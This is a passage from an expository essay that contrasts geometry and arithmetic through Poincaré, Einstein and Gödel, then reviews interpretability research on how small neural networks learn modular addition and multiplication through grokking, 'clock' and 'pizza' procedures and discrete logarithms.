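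Einstein said he could not have formulated the theory of relativity without this view. One of his examples is a rotating system, such as a spinning disc. Measuring rods laid along the rim contract because of their motion, while rods laid along a spoke do not. The number of rods that fit around the rim is therefore more than π times the number that fit across, which contradicts Euclid's geometry. In general relativity, the geometry of space depends on the matter in it, and Einstein thought physicists had to determine that geometry from experience.

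The French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that no experiment could settle whether space is Euclidean. Suppose the angles of a huge triangle made of light rays add up to less than two right angles. We can conclude either that space is non-Euclidean or that space is Euclidean and light travels along curves. Einstein thought Poincaré was right in principle, because experience tests only geometry, *G*, and the laws of physics, *P*, together, so we can keep any *G* by adjusting *P*. But physicists could not yet derive the behaviour of measuring rods and clocks from a theory of atoms, so in practice they had to treat these instruments as what geometry is about.

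Poincaré, however, thought that knowledge of space required more than derivation. He argued that people get their idea of space from movement. If a glass of wine moves towards you, you can step back to make it look as it did before, but you can't undo the swirling of the wine by moving. People learn from such experiences what it means for a rigid body to move. He accepted Hilbert's geometries as valid mathematics but called them incomplete because they left out this psychological side.

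Poincaré and Einstein therefore agree that the axioms alone do not determine the geometry of space. A learner with only the two sets of axioms could prove theorems in both equally well, but would have no reason to choose one over the other to apply to the stars. It could read in a book which one astronomers use, but the book would depend on measurements that somebody had taken.

### Whether arithmetic has rivals

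If arithmetic were like geometry in this respect, there would be rival arithmetics, and text might not show which one is ours. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss thought the two subjects were different. As a young man he had found results that would hold if "Euclidean geometry were not the true one" (quoted in MacTutor), and he later became sure that a second plane geometry was possible. In an 1830 letter to the astronomer Friedrich Bessel, quoted in Ernst Mach's *Space and Geometry from the Point of View of Physical Inquiry*, Gauss wrote that number is purely a product of our minds, but space also has a reality outside them, and we cannot fully dictate its laws in advance.

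Frege drew a similar contrast in his 1884 book on the foundations of arithmetic. He accepted that one can deny the parallel postulate without contradiction, and took this to show that geometry is not part of logic. But he thought that if one merely tries to deny a basic law of number, "complete confusion ensues" (in the translation quoted by Encyclopedia.pub).

Modular arithmetic looks like a counterexample. If we deny the law that zero does not come after any number, by letting 0 come after 11, we get arithmetic on a 12-hour clock, with 0 in place of 12. This arithmetic is not confused, since anyone can write out all the sums and see that they are consistent.

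But clock arithmetic is another structure, not a rival theory of the ordinary numbers. Euclid and Lobachevsky disagree about the same triangle of light rays, so once physicists have fixed what counts as straight, at most one of them is right. Clock addition doesn't conflict with ordinary addition, because a clock sum is the remainder when the ordinary sum is divided by 12. Clock numbers also can't replace ordinary numbers for counting, because two eggs and fourteen eggs would both come out as 2. So a network trained on clock sums that answers 2 to "9 + 5" has not got ordinary addition wrong.

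The two arithmetics, unlike the two geometries, also differ in what they can represent. Each geometry contains a version of the other. Beltrami found the non-Euclidean plane inside Euclid's, and Bolyai and Lobachevsky found a surface in three-dimensional non-Euclidean space on which Euclid's geometry holds. Ordinary arithmetic contains every clock arithmetic because it can describe remainders, but the reverse is impossible because a clock has only finitely many numbers.

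### Gödel's undecidable sentences

Arithmetic's nearest counterpart to the parallel postulate comes from a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. He showed how to write a sentence in the language of arithmetic that the axioms neither prove nor refute. His method works for Peano arithmetic (PA) and for any consistent system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

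Gödel first gave every formula a number. For example, let `0` have the code 1, `S` the code 2 and `=` the code 3. To encode a string, raise the first prime to the code of the first symbol, the second prime to the code of the second symbol, and so on, and multiply the results:

$$\texttt{0=0}\;\mapsto\;2^1\cdot3^3\cdot5^1=270\qquad\qquad \texttt{0=S0}\;\mapsto\;2^1\cdot3^3\cdot5^2\cdot7^1=9450$$

Each number has only one prime factorisation, so we can always recover the string from its number. A derivation is a list of strings and gets a number in the same way. Whether number *p* encodes a derivation of formula number *n* is then a question of arithmetic, which we can settle by calculation for any particular *p* and *n*.

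Gödel then constructed a sentence *G* that PA proves equivalent to the statement that no number encodes a derivation of *G*:

$$G\;\leftrightarrow\;\forall p\;\neg\,\mathrm{Prf}(p,\ulcorner G\urcorner)$$

Here $\ulcorner G\urcorner$ is the number of *G* itself, and Prf(*p*, *n*) means that *p* encodes a derivation of formula *n*. If PA could derive *G*, some number would encode the derivation, and PA could prove this by calculation. That would contradict *G*, so if PA is consistent, it does not derive *G*.

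PA does not derive the negation of *G* either, but the argument for this needs more than consistency. If PA derived it, PA would prove that some number encodes a derivation of *G*, while also proving of each particular number that it does not encode one. No finite derivation from these results would reach a contradiction, so Gödel made a stronger assumption that rules out such cases. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser constructed a different sentence for which consistency is enough. Landsman and Singh therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that *G* is undecidable if and only if PA is consistent.

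*G* now seems to be in the same position as the parallel postulate, because one can add either *G* or its negation to the axioms without contradiction. Suber compares the two cases in *Geometry and Arithmetic are Synthetic* and concludes, against Frege, that arithmetic is no more a part of logic than geometry is.

### Why the two options are not on a par

In geometry, the parallel postulate and its negation both have ordinary interpretations, but *G* and its negation differ. If PA is consistent, no number that one can reach by counting from 0 encodes a derivation of *G*, so *G* is true of the ordinary numbers. Someone who adds the negation of *G* must accept that some number does encode a derivation. That number would have to be non-standard, larger than every ordinary number, and nobody could decode it into a list of strings and check the steps.

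Adding *G* as an axiom doesn't complete arithmetic, because the enlarged system has an undecidable sentence of its own. By contrast, the logician Alfred Tarski showed that suitable axioms are enough to prove or refute every sentence of elementary Euclidean geometry.

Landsman and Singh deny that *G* is true in any absolute sense. On their view, what people call its truth is its provability in some other system. One such system is set theory. Another is PA with an added rule that lets one assert something of every number after deriving it for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Moving to either system means playing a different game. They also argue that anyone who cites Gödel to show that arithmetical truth goes beyond proof already assumes there is a definite series of numbers for *G* to be true of. This is a good criticism of that use of the theorem.

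Landsman and Singh hold that whether a sentence has a derivation in PA is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the answer. Gödel's coding turns the claim that *G* has no derivation in PA into a claim about the whole numbers, which is *G* itself. So if there is a fact about which derivations exist, there is also a fact about whether *G* holds of the ordinary numbers. Landsman and Singh can answer that claims about derivations belong to a further game with its own rules. But suppose someone plays that game with PA and the negation of *G* as axioms. By following its rules, they can derive that PA has a derivation of *G*, though nobody will ever be able to write that derivation down. To call their conclusion mistaken, a formalist has to appeal to which derivations exist, not only to what the player's rules allow.

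## How to tell a learned algorithm from a lookup table: modular addition

It takes experiments to find out whether a particular network calculates by a procedure or from memory, and the small, complete tables of clock arithmetic suit them well. There are three tests:

1. The network answers questions that the experimenter kept out of training.
2. Someone can write down, from the network's weights, how it reaches its answers.
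3. Interfering with a part of the network spoils the answers in the way the written account predicts.

Each test can mislead on its own. A network that has mostly memorised can still do well on held-out pairs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a small network on 75% of the sums modulo 23. After the first stage of training, it got the training sums right, along with any held-out sum whose mirror image it had trained on, such as 9 + 17 if it had seen 17 + 9. It failed on all the others. About 72% of the held-out pairs in such a split have a mirror image in the training set, so the network could score about 72% on them by memorising. It didn't have to learn that order doesn't matter, because its design adds the two inputs together at the start and so always gives the same result for both orders.

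A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. Any table of numbers can be written as a sum of enough waves, so such a formula is informative only if it needs few. Different formulas can also fit almost equally well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial outputs from one known procedure for modular addition, and the formula for a different procedure still explained 81% of the variance in those outputs.

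Interfering with part of a model can show that the part is necessary, but not what it does. Cutting a wire may silence a radio regardless of what the wire carries. The test is much stronger if researchers first use their explanation of the model to predict which changes will harm its performance, which will not, and which answers will go wrong.

### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on equations of the form *a* ∘ *b* = *c*. Each number had its own token "with no internal structure", so a network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. Power and colleagues compared the task to filling in a Sudoku.

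In one run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance for about 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by about a million. They called this delayed improvement grokking. It did not happen for every operation: on $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, networks learned the training equations but did not generalise in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

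This delayed jump doesn't show that a network has found a procedure. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found the same delay in linear regression, which has no neurons (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it in networks trained on images and language, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks (*Omnigrok*, 2022). Researchers had to examine a network's internals to find out what it had learned.

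### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) ordered pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training sums, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get the others right.

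They found that the network represents the numbers as points on circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle $2\pi ka/113$, so counting through all 113 numbers goes around the circle *k* times. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles, and a full turn leaves the position on the circle unchanged, just as adding 113 leaves the remainder unchanged.

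The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the point on the circle. To add angles in this form, it uses two identities from school trigonometry. With $w=2\pi k/113$,

$$\begin{aligned}\cos w(a+b)&=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb\\ \sin w(a+b)&=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb\end{aligned}$$

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score

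$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only if *c* is the correct remainder. The network adds up the scores from the five circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Take 4 + 5 modulo 7. On the circle with frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, so 4 sits at 205.7° and 5 at 257.1°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. In coordinates, 4 is at (−0.901, −0.434) and 5 is at (−0.223, −0.975), and the identities give

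$$\begin{aligned}(-0.901)(-0.223)-(-0.434)(-0.975)&\approx-0.22\\ (-0.434)(-0.223)+(-0.901)(-0.975)&\approx0.98\end{aligned}$$

These are the coordinates of 2. On the circle with frequency 2, every number lies twice as many steps from 0. The two angles add up to four steps there after removing full turns, which is again where 2 sits. The possible answers get these scores:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
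|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One circle is enough to give the right answer, but adding a second widens the gap between its score and the highest-scoring wrong answers from 0.38 to 1.60. This is because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually well apart on another. The extra circles matter more with modulus 113, where the closest wrong answers on a single circle score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a small error could make a wrong answer score highest.

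### Removing frequencies

The formula, a weighted sum of the five cosine scores, explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores for all possible answers to all 12,769 questions. But looking at the weights isn't enough to identify the algorithm. The network's embeddings contain a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use, so someone who examined only the embeddings would wrongly include it in the formula.

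Nanda and colleagues therefore deleted frequencies from the network's scores and measured the cross-entropy loss that training reduces. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the other frequencies had been making the predictions slightly worse. When they blocked the ten signals that carry the five sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the $\ln 113\approx4.73$ that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

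A lookup table should not fail in this way. Nanda and colleagues expected memorised answers to be spread across all the frequencies, so that removing a few would make little difference. The network passes all three tests. Removing the frequencies that should not matter on this account did no damage, which serves as a control for the interventions.

### Why the jump comes late

Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. Training had gone through three phases:

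- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation procedure gradually formed, although the loss on held-out sums hardly changed.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded and held-out accuracy jumped.

The network had thus largely learned the procedure before its answers showed any sign of it. Held-out accuracy can be low even when a network has learned most of a procedure, and it can also be high when the network hasn't learned the procedure it seems to be using.

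The change depends on weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some similar pressure. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained this as a competition between a solution that memorises and one that generalises. The generalising solution reaches the same confidence in its answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. They also predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on a much smaller set of examples, because memorising a few answers takes only small weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that experiments confirmed this prediction. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) adds a theory of how long the transition takes.

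He and colleagues describe the early phase differently. In their network, memorisation already relied on a rough, noisy version of the waves, which weight decay later cleaned up. Both descriptions may be right because the networks had different designs, but memorising and learning a procedure may not always be as separate as they are in the three-phase account.

### The pizza procedure

Other networks get the same answers with a different procedure. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the rotation procedure the "clock". It has to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, and a transformer can do this with attention, the part that combines information from different tokens. When they made the attention constant, a network trained on addition modulo 59 still learned the task, but it used a procedure they call the "pizza".

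This also starts with numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between the two points:

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\;\times\;\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in the large brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs whose sums have the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. For instance, 4 + 5, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all equal 2 modulo 7. The midpoint of 4 and 5 is in the direction 231.4°, at 0.90 of the radius from the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 6 is in the same direction at 0.22, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 is in the opposite direction, 51.4°, at 0.62. To find the answer, the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is near. It can do this with absolute values, which are easier for its neurons to compute than products.

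The procedure works poorly when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines cross. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network left with one circle should therefore, unlike a clock network, fail on pairs with certain differences *a* − *b*.

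Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time and deleted the rest. As predicted, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers being added. With only its main circle, it got 32.8% of all sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, since numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. This is stronger evidence than a general drop in performance, because the sums that would go wrong could be predicted from the written account.

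The clock and pizza algorithms don't account for every network. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, and among deeper ones the share was between 6% and 12%. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve and still got every held-out sum right. Zhong and colleagues left it to later research to explain how these networks work, so at that point the networks had passed only the first test.

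### A shared scheme

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all the known solutions follow one scheme, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1, 10 is the only number in that range that meets both conditions.

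A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split up in this way, but circles provide a rough substitute. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3. With frequency 2, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6. If one set of neurons narrows the answer to 1, 2 or 3, and another narrows it to 5, 2 or 6, the answer must be 2. McCracken and colleagues call such groups of neighbours approximate cosets.

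They also proved that a network needs few frequencies. For modulus 113, their formula implies that with six frequencies picked at random, there is at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. This is consistent with the small number of frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found.

McCracken and colleagues tested the scheme on networks with one to four layers and many settings. They could replace most neurons in the first layer with simple waves and keep full accuracy. With modulus 66, which is 6 × 11, networks tended to use frequencies that divide the modulus, for which the groups are exact. For example, frequency 11 sorts the numbers by their remainder after division by 6. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports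 a multidimensional form of the theorem in networks that add lists of remainders entry by entry.

Whether this makes the clock and the pizza one algorithm depends on how much detail one ignores. They fail on different sums when only one circle is left, so predicting a damaged network's mistakes still requires telling them apart. But if McCracken and colleagues are right, networks that look very different have learned related methods.

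### Why training finds waves

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that waves can represent modular addition without training having to find them. One explanation of why training does find them comes from He and colleagues, who studied a two-layer network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. A neuron starts with random weights, one for each number, and any such list of 23 weights is a mixture of 11 frequencies and a constant. Early in training, each frequency grows independently of the others. It grows faster if it starts out strong and if its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are properly aligned. The growth compounds, so one frequency soon dominates, and the random starting weights determine which. They proved this for neurons that square their input and start with small weights, a simplification of the ordinary neurons in their main experiments.

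A single neuron of this kind also adds to the scores of wrong answers. These errors mostly cancel across neurons whose waves are shifted by different amounts, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote. In the idealised case, the score for each possible answer to *x* + *y* is proportional to −1, plus 23/2 if the answer is correct, plus 23/4 if it equals 2*x* or 2*y* modulo 23. For 17 + 9, the correct answer, 3, scores 10.5. The scheme also wrongly raises the scores of 11 and 18, which are twice 17 and twice 9 modulo 23, but only to 4.75. All other answers score −1.

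Their account implies that the only part of a neuron's response that matters is the part that is the same for an input and its negative. To test this, they replaced the response function in a trained network. With $x^2$, which gives the same output for an input and its negative, the network still got every sum right. With $x^3$, which does not, it got 3.6% right, about what guessing would achieve.

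Researchers have extended these results beyond addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) covers every finite group in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, including modular addition with any modulus. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a related procedure for modular multiplication, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) mentions reports of similar wave patterns in large language models doing arithmetic.

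The training method also affects how many frequencies a network needs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained the standard way to add modulo 31 needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with a different learning rule needed 9.3.

### The objection from the closed table

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the network has learned only the regularities of one table, with a fixed set of 113 symbols. Someone who understands clock addition can switch to a 114-hour clock without practice, but this network would need new weights. The sceptic is right that the network has not learned addition in general, and certainly not the addition of ordinary numbers, of which there are infinitely many.

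Learning a table's regularities is different from storing its entries. Nanda and colleagues' network correctly worked out about 8,900 answers that were not in its training data. Power and colleagues found with $x^3+xy^2+y$ that a closed table doesn't guarantee such success. On the structural view, these regularities are all there is to know about the numbers modulo 113, though the network still can't use those numbers to count objects.

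The result shows that a network can learn from equations alone that the numbers form a cycle, since the tokens themselves carried no information about this. Unlike ordinary text, though, the training equations were all correct and all about the same operation. The form of the symbols hardly seems to matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating network on sums in which each number was a fixed picture, and that network also learned to add with trigonometric identities.

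However, one cannot tell from the equations which symbol stands for 1. Multiplying every number by 3 modulo 7 turns 4 + 5 = 2 into 5 + 1 = 6, which is also correct, and the same holds for every other sum. Only 0 stands out, because adding it changes nothing. In the network trained on sums modulo 113, the neighbours of 0 on the circle with frequency 14 are 8 and 105, and the sums give no reason to prefer the usual counting order to this one.

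## How a network learns modular multiplication

In a network that does clock addition, each number has a place on a circle, and adding 3 moves every number the same distance. Multiplying by 3 moves them different distances. Modulo 7, it takes 1 to 3, 2 to 6 and 3 to 2, which are moves of two, four and six places. Rotation can still be used for multiplication if the numbers are put in a different order.

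### Logarithms on a clock

Start with 1 and keep multiplying by 3 modulo 7. The results run through every number from 1 to 6 before returning to 1:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent above a number is its discrete logarithm to the base 3. Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so anyone with this table can multiply by adding. For 4 × 5, the logarithms happen to be 4 and 5, which add up to 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same result, because 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

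Zero has no logarithm, since no power of 3 is 0 modulo 7. The base also matters, because the powers of 2 modulo 7 are 1, 2, 4 and then 1 again, which misses half the nonzero numbers. Every prime modulus has at least one base whose powers reach all the nonzero numbers.

Here is the multiplication table modulo 7, first in counting order and then in the order of the logarithms:

$$\begin{array}{c|cccccc}\times&1&2&3&4&5&6\\\hline1&1&2&3&4&5&6\\2&2&4&6&1&3&5\\3&3&6&2&5&1&4\\4&4&1&5&2&6&3\\5&5&3&1&6&4&2\\6&6&5&4&3&2&1\end{array}\qquad\qquad\begin{array}{c|cccccc}\times&1&3&2&6&4&5\\\hline1&1&3&2&6&4&5\\3&3&2&6&4&5&1\\2&2&6&4&5&1&3\\6&6&4&5&1&3&2\\4&4&5&1&3&2&6\\5&5&1&3&2&6&4\end{array}$$

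In the second table, each row is the row above shifted one place to the left, with the number that drops off reappearing on the right. The addition table for a six-hour clock has the same pattern. A network could therefore multiply with the rotation procedure it uses for addition, if it first converted each number to its logarithm and then converted the result back.

### Looking for waves in the wrong order

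Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) took the first close look at a transformer that multiplies, in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The networks that added relied on a few frequencies, while those that multiplied seemed to use every frequency about equally, mostly as cosines. Networks therefore appeared to multiply in a messier way than they add, but the researchers did not try to write down a formula for what the multiplying networks computed.

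They had measured frequencies in counting order, however, and a regular wave in the order of the logarithms looks irregular there. The simplest such wave alternates between +1 and −1 along the sequence 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. In counting order its values are +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1. To write them as a sum of waves in counting order, one needs all three frequencies that exist modulo 7, in equal strength:

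$$\frac{2}{\sqrt7}\left(\sin\frac{2\pi a}{7}+\sin\frac{4\pi a}{7}-\sin\frac{6\pi a}{7}\right)$$

For *a* = 1 this gives (2/2.646) × (0.782 + 0.975 − 0.434), which is 1. By a result of Gauss's, for any prime modulus, one frequency in log order, with its sine and cosine equally strong, spreads evenly over all the frequencies in counting order. A very orderly multiplying network should therefore produce a flat spectrum in counting order. Random weights would also produce a fairly flat one, so this spectrum can't be used to distinguish the two.

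Two other groups did put the numbers in log order that year. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, worked out by hand weights that let a two-layer network multiply correctly. Their formula uses the discrete logarithm, and one extra neuron handles zero. They then trained a network with 500 neurons on half the products modulo 97, rearranged its weights by logarithm, and found neurons with regular waves like those in the formula. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found the striped pattern of the second table above in networks trained modulo 61, again only after rearranging by logarithm.

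Neither group studied transformers, so Furuta and colleagues' result still had no tested explanation.

### Four frequencies in log order

In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026), Huu Danh Nguyen trained a network to multiply modulo 113. Nguyen copied the design and settings of the best-known experiment on modular addition, including the modulus, and changed only the operation. The network trained on 3,763 of the 12,544 products of the numbers from 1 to 112, and had memorised these by about epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). Between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, its loss on the held-out products fell almost to zero, and it eventually got all of them right.

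Nguyen then analysed the same weights in both orders, using base-3 logarithms. The Gini coefficient in the first row is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if one dominates.

| | Counting order | Log order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the frequencies in the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies more than five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their response at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
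| Average share of a neuron's strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. On Nguyen's account, the network places each number on circles according to its logarithm, adds the angles with the same trigonometric identities as in addition, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

$$\sum_{k\in\{2,8,47,56\}}A_k\cos\frac{2\pi k\,(\log a+\log b-\log c)}{112}$$

where $A_k$ is the strength of frequency *k*. Modulo 7, with frequency 1, the numbers sit 60° apart in log order. The number 4 is at 240° and 5 is at 300°. Together they make 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the place of 6.

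Nguyen says that earlier work, including papers by Doshi and colleagues and by Furuta and colleagues, missed this structure because it used counting order. This is fair to Furuta and colleagues but wrong about Doshi and colleagues, who had rearranged their trained network. The new finding is that a transformer needs so few frequencies in log order.

### An untested prediction

This network passes the first test for a learned algorithm, since it answers held-out questions. Nguyen also gave a formula for how it reaches its answers, but did not report how much of the variation in the network's scores the formula explains (for the addition network, it was 95%). Nguyen also did not delete any frequencies to test whether the network needs them. The spectra, and neuron responses that form diagonal stripes in log order, show that the waves are there. It would be surprising if the network did not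 use them, but that is still an inference.

The formula predicts that deleting frequency 47 should make the network begin to confuse the right answer with its negative, and that deleting any of the other three frequencies should not. On this clock 112 is −1 and its logarithm is 56, so multiplying a number by −1 adds 56 to its logarithm. For an even frequency, that is a whole number of turns, so frequencies 2, 8 and 56 always give a number and its negative the same score. Only frequency 47 can give 5 and 108 different scores. Someone could check this prediction in an afternoon. Researchers who studied the "pizza" procedure for addition correctly predicted mistakes in this way, and a similar success here would be much stronger evidence than another spectrum.

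The even frequencies may also explain the cosines that Furuta and colleagues saw. A cosine has the same value for a number and its negative, and so does any wave in log order with an even frequency. Their networks would show a bias towards cosines if most of their log frequencies were even, as three of the four are here.

Other reasons for caution are that *The Discrete-Log Clock* is a short workshop paper by one author, and that its task left out zero, which a log-based procedure must handle separately. In follow-up runs on ten primes from 59 to 113, the networks used between four and seven main frequencies, but modulo 113 only about 80% of the random starting points led to this mechanism. Nguyen does not describe what the networks from the rest learned, and accepts that other procedures are possible.

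### Evidence from other learners

Mallinar and colleagues came closer to an intervention. They mixed each number's code with the codes of the others, using a random pattern that shifts by one place from row to row, as the second multiplication table does. For multiplication, they arranged the pattern in log order. Trained on 17.5% of the table, networks that received these inputs answered every held-out question correctly within several hundred epochs, while networks that received the plain codes still had not done so after 3,000. The log order therefore helps a network learn to multiply. But because the researchers made the change before training and not after it, the result doesn't prove that a network without this help learns the same procedure.

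The pattern also appears in learners that are not neural networks. A kernel machine answers a question by comparing it with all the training questions, using a fixed measure of similarity. Mallinar and colleagues let the machine revise that measure repeatedly, giving more weight to whatever had most affected its answers. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose from almost zero to 100%, and the revised measure showed stripes when the researchers sorted the numbers by their logarithms to base 2. That such different learning methods arrive at the same order suggests that the order comes from the multiplication table.

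*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) covers the complete multiplication table, including zero, for the moduli 113, 143, 154 and 165. The last three are not prime, so multiplying by some nonzero numbers loses information. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 are both 12, so knowing that the product is 12 and one factor is 3 doesn't determine the other factor. With such a modulus, no single logarithm works for all the numbers.

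Logarithms still work within smaller classes of numbers. Two numbers belong to the same class if they have the same greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a class because each has greatest common divisor 3 with 15. Within this class 6 behaves like 1, since multiplying by 6 leaves every member unchanged. For example, 6 × 9 = 54, which equals 9 modulo 15. The powers of 3 run through the class in the order 3, 9, 12, 6. Multiplying a member by 4 or by 14 moves it two places along this cycle, so both give the same product.

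Chen and colleagues concentrated on modulus 165, which has eight such classes. The largest contains the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165. The powers of a single base don't include all 80, so each number needs several logarithms. When the embedding was rearranged by these logarithms, 8 of the 79 available frequencies carried 97% of the variation in that class, and four other classes gave similar results. One part of the attention mechanism responded mainly to which classes the two numbers belonged to. A formula based on logarithms within classes explained 71% of the variation in the network's scores for the largest class and up to 99% for the others.

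This result, from a separate group and on a harder task, supports the idea. But Chen and colleagues call their evidence "only correlational", and they too leave deletion experiments for later.

### A small table and a shared procedure

If this account is right, a network that multiplies has learned both a table and an algorithm. The table gives the logarithm of each of the 112 numbers, and the embedding stores these logarithms as positions on circles. The network can't calculate the positions from the tokens, so it needs a separate entry for every number. The algorithm adds the angles in the same way for every pair of numbers. The output weights also contain the table, in reverse, to convert a logarithm back to a number.

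People multiplied this way for more than three centuries. An engineer would look up the logarithms of two numbers in a book, add them, and find the number whose logarithm was the sum. The book was a table of logarithms and did not list the product of each pair of numbers.

Two tables of 112 entries thus replace a table of 12,544 products. This lets the network compute the 8,781 products that it never saw. The two tables don't save storage, since the embedding alone has 14,336 weights, and the network had no difficulty memorising its training products at first.

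The training examples contain enough information to find the logarithms. Each example gives an equation relating the logarithms of the two factors to the logarithm of their product. Modulo 7, the example 3 × 3 = 2 shows that the logarithm of 2 is twice that of 3, and 3 × 2 = 6 shows that the logarithm of 6 is three times that of 3. With modulus 113 there are 112 unknown logarithms and 3,763 equations. Since each equation involves three numbers, each number appears in about 100 of them. Training ends with positions that satisfy these equations, though it does not solve them one at a time as a person might.

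Furuta and colleagues trained a transformer on addition, froze everything except the weights that embed the input tokens and score the possible answers, and then trained those weights on multiplication. The network learned to multiply, and with small training sets it did so faster than a fresh network. This is expected if the middle of the network combines angles, because that step is the same whether the angles come from numbers or from their logarithms. When the researchers instead froze the embedding from addition and trained the rest on multiplication, the network failed to generalise, because the embedding's positions for numbers suit addition but not multiplication.

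I would not rest the whole case on these transfers.

Freezing the middle of a network trained on subtraction made it hard to learn any of the operations, even subtraction, so a failed transfer does not necessarily mean that two procedures differ. Networks also learned to multiply when the embedding consisted of frozen random numbers, so any conversion into logarithms must have happened in later layers.

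The same scheme helps to explain which operations networks learn easily. Doshi and colleagues propose that training succeeds on any operation of the form

$$h\big(g_1(a)+g_2(b)\big)$$

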